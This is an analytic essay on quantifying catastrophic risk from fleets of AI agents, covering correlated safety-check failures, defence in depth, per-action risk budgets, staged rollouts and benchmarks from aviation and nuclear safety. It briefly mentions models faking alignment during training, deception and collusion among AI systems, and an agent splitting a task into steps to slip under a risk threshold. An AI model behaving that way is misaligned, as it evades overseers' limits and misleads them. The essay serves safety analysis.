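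The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's side is a repeat of the test. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included Kelly studied 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team reached the same conclusion about independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not claim that using several versions was useless.

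Researchers are now asking the same question about AI-written programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) separates whether the versions fail independently from whether combining them reduces errors enough to be worthwhile. Both questions apply to safeguards, since checks that share some failures can still be much better than one.

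### Why separate work produces shared failures

A year before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how versions can fail together even if nobody copies anyone. Let θ (theta) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is θ². Over all inputs,

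chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term, so it holds only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even when each programmer works alone.

The same reasoning applies to safety checks. Suppose 1% of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each check independently misses a tenth of these and none of the others. Each check's overall miss rate is one in 1,000, as before. The chance that two checks both miss a harmful action is 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is what the beta-factor model gave with a β of 0.1. For three checks it is one in 100,000, compared with one in a billion if their misses were fully independent. Here the third check does help, but only by a factor of ten, because it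 misses a tenth of the same hard cases.

The result also depends on what share of harmful actions are hard cases. If 10% were, three checks would let through one in 10,000 harmful actions. An operator who measured the miss rate mostly on easy cases would underestimate p, and assuming independence would lower the estimate further.

In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assume an average failure rate of two in 10,000, with no failures on about 99% of inputs and a 10% failure rate on the hardest ones. Voting among five versions cuts the failure rate about 100-fold, while the formula for independent failures predicts an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of the five that formula predicts.

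Adding versions to a vote can even raise the failure rate. If most versions fail on some input, a larger vote makes a wrong answer more likely. In one example, the failure rate never falls below five in a million, however many versions vote. In another, it is lowest with seven versions and then rises. Checks that can each block an action avoid this problem, because an extra check can only reduce what gets through, though it may also block more harmless actions.

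The theory describes versions drawn at random, but Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular versions may never fail on the same input, which is better than if their failures were independent. An operator can therefore gain by choosing checks with different weaknesses rather than relying on separate development to produce them.

Proving that the checks are independent is much harder. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion harmful test actions without a joint miss to show directly that three checks together miss at most one harmful action in a billion.

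### Do AI safety techniques share weaknesses?

Safety engineers call using several overlapping protections defence in depth, and AI companies increasingly describe their own approach this way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much protection it offers if the layers share weaknesses. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

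The paper compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, checking each against seven conditions under which it might fail. Three of the techniques are close relatives:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

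All three share five of the seven weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims, or if judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing one. Dung and Mai trace the overlap to the training process that all three depend on. These techniques are also the cheapest to apply, so a developer who adds the cheapest layers first may get less protection than the number of layers suggests.

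Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering detects and alters patterns in a model's internal activity. According to the paper's table, the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model might generalise from its training in a dangerous way. But nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, and the researchers say the two techniques may not be compatible.

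Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different cases from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. In the beta-factor model, if the existing check misses one harmful action in 1,000, adding an equally good check that shares a tenth of its failures reduces the misses to one in 10,000. Adding an independent check that misses 5% reduces them to one in 20,000, even though that check is 50 times less reliable.

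The paper supports this strategy better than it supports any particular estimate of risk. Its ratings come from theoretical argument, and the paper describes them as exploratory and highly uncertain. The table and the text also disagree in places. For iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task among weaker AI systems, the table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but according to the text both may occur. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition might also fail in different cases when it arises, so the table doesn't give β.

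The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, the layers closest to an agent's individual actions. As the PyPI attack showed, a monitor that relies on the agent's own account of its actions can repeat the agent's mistake.

### Many small failures at once

Some harms become catastrophic only in large numbers. A bank can correct one wrong payment, but thousands on the same day might leave it unable to operate. Suppose that, on average, one in a million of the example fleet's calls fails in some minor way, and that 10,000 such failures in a day would be catastrophic.

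If the calls fail independently, the fleet has about 1,000 failures a day, rarely more than 100 above or below that. The chance of reaching 10,000 in a day is below 10^-6,000. But suppose all the failures come from a fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes one call in 1,000 fail that day. The average rate is still one in a million, but a day with the fault has about a million failures. The chance of at least one such day in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%.

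In the second case, a month has a 97% chance of passing without any failures, so over a short record the fleet that can have a catastrophe would usually look safer than the one that can't.

The danger is greatest when failures cluster just enough to cross the threshold. Every row of the table has the same average rate of one in a million.

| How often the fault strikes | Share of calls that fail that day | Failures that day | Chance of at least one catastrophic day in a year |
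|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1 in a million, every day | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 day in 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 31% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 million | 0.4% |

Markov's inequality also limits how often catastrophic days can happen, however the failures are linked. Each catastrophic day has at least 10,000 failures, and the average is 1,000 a day, so at most one day in ten can be catastrophic. That limit is far too loose to be reassuring here, but it becomes useful when the average is very small compared with the threshold.

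Shared faults may also matter for California's single-incident rule. If one faulty update caused billions of small losses, the case for counting them as one incident would be much stronger than if they were unrelated.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed the Windows computers that received it. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals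 ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and cancelled hospital appointments. If the same number of crashes had been spread over several years, few people outside the affected offices would have noticed.

The update also passed several checks that all missed the same fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs, while another supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed because the tests accepted any value for the 21st input, and so did the first few updates of this type. Four of those updates, released in March and April, worked without trouble, but none used the faulty part, so their success was no evidence that it worked. An update on 19 July was the first to need the missing value. CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved it because the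 validator also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike responded by adding checks for the mismatch, testing each input with specific values, and releasing future updates in stages. A staged release limits how many failures a shared fault can cause before someone notices. On the example fleet's bad day, about 700 calls fail every minute. If the operator took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty change, as CrowdStrike did, about 54,000 calls would fail. If the change had first gone to only 1% of calls, about 540 would fail. Staged releases help only when a change introduces the fault and someone detects it before the next stage.

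### Which way does correlation cut?

Whether shared causes raise the risk depends on what a catastrophe requires. To isolate their effect, we have to keep the failure rate of each call or check fixed and change only how strongly the failures are linked.

| What a catastrophe requires | Effect of stronger links between failures |
|---|---|
| Any one failure | Lowers the chance |
| Failure of every safeguard | Raises the chance |
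| Many failures at once, far above the usual number | Raises the chance, until the bad periods become very rare |
| Many failures, but fewer than the usual number | Lowers the chance |

The last row would apply if the fleet with 1,000 failures a day had a threshold of 100. Independent failures would then exceed the threshold every day, while the fault that strikes one day in 1,000 would push failures past it in only 31% of years.

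Many calculations include more than one of these cases, so it is safest to work out p first, accounting for the links between the safeguards, and then combine the risk across calls. Suppose again that one in a million of the fleet's calls is harmful and that two checks each miss one harmful action in 1,000, with a tenth of those misses shared. Now suppose the shared misses all come from a flaw in one in ten versions of the safety software, and that the fleet uses one version for the whole year. If that version has the flaw, both checks miss the same one in 1,000 harmful actions.

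An analyst who assumed independence throughout would expect 0.37 catastrophes in the year and a 31% chance of at least one. The correct chance is 33%, because a flawed version makes a catastrophe practically certain and a sound version has a 26% chance of causing at least one. The two mistakes nearly cancel in the estimated chance, but the expected number of catastrophes is 37, a hundred times the analyst's estimate.

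## Working back from a tolerable total to a limit per action

The calculations so far have started from p and N and ended with the chance of a catastrophe. An operator who has already decided how high a chance is tolerable can run the formula backwards to find how small p has to be. Call the tolerable chance of at least one catastrophe P. Setting 1 − e^(−Np) equal to P gives e^(−Np) = 1 − P, and taking logarithms gives

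p = −ln(1 − P) / N

When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is close to P, so the limit is roughly P divided by N. The table applies the formula to the example fleet, first for all 365 billion calls a year and then for only the 8 million irreversible calls a day, assuming no other calls can cause a catastrophe.

| Tolerable chance in a year | Limit per call, all calls | Limit per irreversible call | Clean traffic needed to show it |
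|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 × 10^-12 | 2.4 × 10^-10 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 2.9 × 10^-13 | 3.6 × 10^-11 | 28 years |
| 1% | 2.75 × 10^-14 | 3.4 × 10^-12 | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 2.7 × 10^-15 | 3.4 × 10^-13 | 3,000 years |

For a 1% chance a year, the limit is about 36,000 times lower than the fleet's assumed p of one in a billion.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but dividing P by N gives a limit that holds however they are linked, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than Np. For the fleet, that limit is 2.74 × 10^-14, almost the same as the formula's. It can be much stricter than necessary when failures are linked. The fleet that ran one version a year, with one version in 100 flawed, also had a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, although its average p was one in a billion, far above that limit.

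The last column of the table comes from the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 2.75 × 10^-14, the operator would need about 109 trillion calls without a catastrophe, or 300 years of the fleet's traffic. Counting only irreversible calls doesn't shorten the wait, since the fleet makes fewer of those. A bigger fleet doesn't shorten it either, because N cancels out and the number of years is always 3 / −ln(1 − P).

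### Why testing can't reach such limits

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies the same reversed formula to aircraft software that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so the limit is 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. A test long enough to expect one failure would take 10^10 hours, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

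Copies of an agent are much cheaper than copies of a flight computer, but 109 trillion test calls would still take 300 times the computing power the fleet uses in a year. Testing on real traffic exposes the public to the risk.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is more useful for agents than for aircraft. Testing can run much faster than real use if a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million-year test shrinks to 16 days. If an agent fleet's tolerable total risk is 1% a year, the number of clean tests needed is about 300 times the number of dangerous actions in a year. That is 870 billion tests for a fleet making 8 million irreversible calls a day, but only about 1.1 million for a fleet making ten a day. An operator could run the smaller number before release, provided the tests resembled real use.

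Other specialists also expect such cases to be rare. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only fairly modest claims about software can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but doubts that this would be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting less reliable systems and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and dislike both options.

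### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft makers work to a limit of about 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft's systems. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a total of 10^-7 per flight hour for systems. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9.

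Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 78.3 million flight hours by commercial jets in 2025. If every jet had one failure condition exactly at the limit, those conditions would cause an accident about once in 13 years. With 100 per jet, they would cause almost eight a year. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, about three a year, including some with causes other than system failures, such as collisions. That count leaves out the Air India crash of 2025 because investigators had not yet settled its category. Most systems must therefore be well inside their limits, or aircraft must have far fewer than 100 such conditions.

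IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes turboprops and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. With nearly 40 million flights a year, that rate still means about seven fatal accidents a year.

The accident record is too short to confirm that a particular failure meets the limit. Jets have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959. Even if the failure had never happened in that time, the rule of three would show only that its rate was below about 1.5 in a billion per hour.

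Manufacturers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure, and then have to show that the parts fail independently. The FAA doesn't accept the number alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA relies on a strict development process, which is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, and says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

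The example fleet's risk of one in a billion per call is numerically the same as the aviation limit per flight hour, but the fleet's yearly calls outnumber jets' yearly flight hours by about 4,700 to 1. At that probability, the expected number of catastrophes per year is 365 for the fleet and 0.08 for a single failure condition across all jets.

### Core damage in nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much looser target for a much smaller exposure. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), an NRC staff paper, uses an objective of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. It is based on two goals for people who live near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other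 causes. The staff wanted to keep the core-damage figure as a secondary benchmark, partly because it could be stricter than the health goals for most plants. They also described the goals as aims rather than limits.

The United States has a little under 100 power reactors. If each just met the objective, the chance of at least one core-damage accident would be about 1% a year and 33% over 40 years. The yearly figure is the same as the tolerable chance used here for the fleet of agents.

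Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the same rate would give two expected accidents. The best-known core meltdowns at power plants are those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With two expected, the chance of three or more is 32%, so the record is compatible with the objective, but also with a rate several times higher. One tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would raise the total to five.

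### An agent that accepts small risks

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total unless someone also counts the actions. Suppose an agent takes any action that it judges to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If 10,000 of the example fleet's daily calls carry a risk just under that threshold, they add about 0.01 expected catastrophes a day, or 3.65 a year. The chance of at least one in a year is about 97%, even if the other 999,990,000 daily calls carry no risk.

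In a single day, those calls use up the risk allowed for the whole year under a 1% limit. If they were the only source of risk, the threshold would have to be 2.75 × 10^-9, about 360 times lower. An agent could also get round a fixed threshold by splitting a task into steps. An action with a risk of one in 100,000 would fail the test, but 20 steps with a risk of one in two million each would all pass, though their combined risk is about the same.

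A running total avoids both problems. The operator adds up the judged risks of all calls accepted that day and requires human approval once the total reaches the daily allowance. For a yearly risk of 1%, the allowance is 2.75 × 10^-5 a day, enough for 27 calls at one in a million each.

The running total is still only as accurate as the agent's estimates. If the estimates are ten times too high, the yearly chance from the 10,000 calls is 31% instead of 97%. If they are ten times too low, the expected number rises to 36.5 a year.

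Overestimates and underestimates of risk don't cancel out. Suppose that among calls judged to carry a one-in-a-million risk, the true risk is equally likely to be a tenth of that, exactly that or ten times that. The average true risk is then 3.7 in a million, because the high values add far more than the low ones take away. The expected number rises from 3.65 to 13.5 a year.

Rare large errors can matter as much as common small ones. Suppose the fleet considers 1,000 actions a day that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The agents should refuse them all, but they mistakenly take one in 1,000. That one action a day adds a 31% chance of a catastrophe over the year. To keep the risk from these mistakes to 1% a year, the agents could mistakenly take at most one in 36,000.

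All copies of a model are also likely to make the same misjudgements. Suppose the operator sets the stricter threshold of 2.75 × 10^-9, and there is a 10% chance that the model's estimates are all 100 times too low. The yearly chance is then 1% if the estimates are right and 63% if they are wrong, for an overall chance of about 7%. A second, unrelated method of estimating risk would help more than having more copies check each other.

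### Dividing a total

When several sources of risk share one total, their expected numbers add up, so an operator can divide −ln(1 − P) among them in any proportion. If the example fleet gives half of its 1% allowance to the 8 million irreversible calls and half to all the others, the limit is 1.7 × 10^-12 for each irreversible call and 1.4 × 10^-14 for each other call. A sensible division sets higher limits for the calls whose risk is hardest to reduce.

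Steps in a chain are different because all of them have to go wrong. If the fleet's yearly chance of a catastrophe is capped at 1%, the limit per session is 1.4 × 10^-12. If a catastrophe takes three steps in a row, each step can go wrong about once in 9,000 times, given that the earlier ones have, since 1/9,000 cubed is about 1.4 × 10^-12.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) also divides a total over time. Its framework monitors a deployed AI system and estimates how much risk comes from the system's datasets, hardware and models. Each of these three components has a budget, the most risk it may contribute. The aim is to keep the chance that any component exceeds its budget during the next T time steps to at most δ (delta). One theorem gives each component a share of δ at each step, and the guarantee holds if the shares add up to no more than δ. Equal shares are δ/(3T), which Banerjee and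 Raju describe as easy to use but not necessarily efficient. For a δ of 1% and one step a day for a year, each share is about nine in a million.

The theorem has a demanding condition. Any underestimate of the chance of exceeding a budget must stay within a known margin, and with equal shares that margin can't be larger than the share itself. An estimate of four in a million that was ten times too low would break the condition. The guarantee also covers only whether the system stays within its budgets. A system can stay within all three for the whole year and still cause a catastrophe, because a budget allows some risk.

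Dividing a total among companies also requires someone to add up the shares. If five developers each ran a fleet with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that at least one fleet did so would be 4.9% a year and 39% over ten years. To keep the combined chance at 1% a year, each developer would have to stay near 0.2%, and a sixth developer would lower everyone's share.

Aviation has a similar gap. The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it should not happen in the whole operating life of one type of aircraft, so the limit does not have to fall when manufacturers introduce more types. The limit was also based on an assumed 100 failure conditions per aircraft, so an aircraft with 200, each at the limit, would have twice the intended total risk.

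### Fewer actions or safer ones

The expected number of catastrophes is proportional to both N and p. Suppose only irreversible calls can cause a catastrophe, and each has a p of 10^-10. The expected number for the example fleet is then 0.29 a year, which means a 25% chance of at least one. Halving either the number of irreversible calls or their p lowers that chance to 14%. Lowering it to 1% requires a 29-fold reduction in the product of the two.

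An operator can verify a reduction in N by counting irreversible calls in the fleet's logs, while no practical test could confirm that p has fallen to 3.4 × 10^-12. To reduce N, the operator could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that people can recall them, or move deleted files to an archive instead of erasing them. Each irreversible call removed from the yearly total also lowers the number of clean tests needed by about 300. Extra checks that lower p are worth having, but their benefit is harder to measure, and checks that fail on the same actions give much less protection than their separate miss rates suggest.

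Neither approach helps much with a badly flawed version. In the earlier example, such a version has a p of 10^-7 and causes its first catastrophe after about 14 minutes on average. Cutting the fleet's volume to a tenth would only raise that average to about 2.4 hours.

### Releasing a new version in stages

To guard against flawed versions, an operator can first release each new version to a small share of calls and watch for less serious failures that the same flaw would cause more often. These might include an agent using a password it shouldn't have. If the operator waited for a catastrophe instead, a staged release would reduce the number of catastrophes but would not prevent the first.

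Suppose a flaw causes w warning signs for every catastrophe, and the operator stops the version after the first warning sign. Since the events come in random order, the chance that the first event is a catastrophe is 1/(w + 1). A catastrophe can also happen between the first warning sign and the stop. The table assumes that stopping the version takes an hour, that the flawed version has a p of 10^-7 per call, and that each stage lasts long enough for a warning sign to appear.

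| Warning signs per catastrophe | Flawed version on all calls | On 1% of calls | On 0.1% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 13% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Each figure is the chance that the flawed version causes at least one catastrophe. When the version runs on all calls, warning signs hardly help, because it causes about four catastrophes during the hour it takes to stop it. When it runs on 1% of calls, that hour adds only about a 4% chance of a catastrophe, and going from 10 warning signs per catastrophe to 100 lowers the total chance substantially. Beyond 100, stopping the version faster or making the first stage smaller helps more than adding warning signs.

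If the fleet switches versions every week and one version in 100 is flawed, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 41% without a staged rollout. With 100 warning signs per catastrophe and a first stage of 1%, the chance falls to about 2.6%.

The stage also has to last long enough for warning signs to appear. By the rule of three, the operator needs to expect about three warning signs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 100 warning signs per catastrophe, the flawed version produces three in about 300,000 calls, which a 1% stage handles in 43 minutes. A weaker flaw, with p = 10^-9, would need 30 million calls, or three days. If the operator ended the stage sooner, it would have to keep watching for warning signs after full release, though a weak flaw also causes fewer catastrophes before someone stops it.

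Sound versions produce warning signs too, which can make a flaw harder to detect. At a 1% stage, the flawed version adds about 100 warning signs a day. If a sound version produces ten a day, the jump is obvious. If it produces 10,000, the daily number varies by about 100 through chance alone, and the accumulated excess would take about nine days to reach three times the chance variation. By then, the flawed version would have caused about nine catastrophes. Warning signs are therefore useful when they are at least a hundred times as common as catastrophes and rare in sound versions.

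Aviation gives an idea of how common such signs can be. Of the 306 jet accidents that Boeing counts for 2016 to 2025, 275 killed nobody, or about nine for each fatal one. If fatal and nonfatal accidents had the same mix of causes, an airline that acted on the first accident from each cause would be too late about one time in ten. The real figure is probably worse, because many minor accidents have different causes from fatal ones. In 2025, for example, tail strikes on landing made up a quarter of the 36 accidents but none of the fatal ones.

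Staged releases do nothing about risks that every version has in common, and they miss flaws that give no early signs.

### Does p fall as people fix failures?

All these limits depend on p staying the same, but people find failures and fix them, so a fleet that starts above its limit may drop below it.

This has happened in aviation. According to Boeing, the rate of fatal jet accidents fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 while the number of flights rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the 2025 rate for the newest generation of aircraft at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's. But the industry learned partly from 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, and nobody could learn that way from a catastrophe that was irreversible for everyone.

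Butler and Finelli tested the objection with data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of fixing bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it. Reaching the aircraft limit of 2.78 × 10^-15 would require removing 23 bugs, the last with a failure rate of about 9 × 10^-15 per input. Finding that last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from tens of thousands of years to 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data and that every fix works.

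The same thing would happen to the example fleet. To get below 2.75 × 10^-14 per call, the operator would have to remove flaws with rates only slightly higher. At today's volume, a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 10^13 calls would go undetected for 27 years on average, until it caused a catastrophe. If the flaw produced 100 warning signs per catastrophe, the first would appear after about 100 days, so fixing failures works best when minor failures reveal the flaws that cause catastrophes.

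If a fleet's volume doubles every six months, p must halve every six months to keep the expected total constant. By comparison, aviation took a decade to cut its fatal accident rate by 60%.
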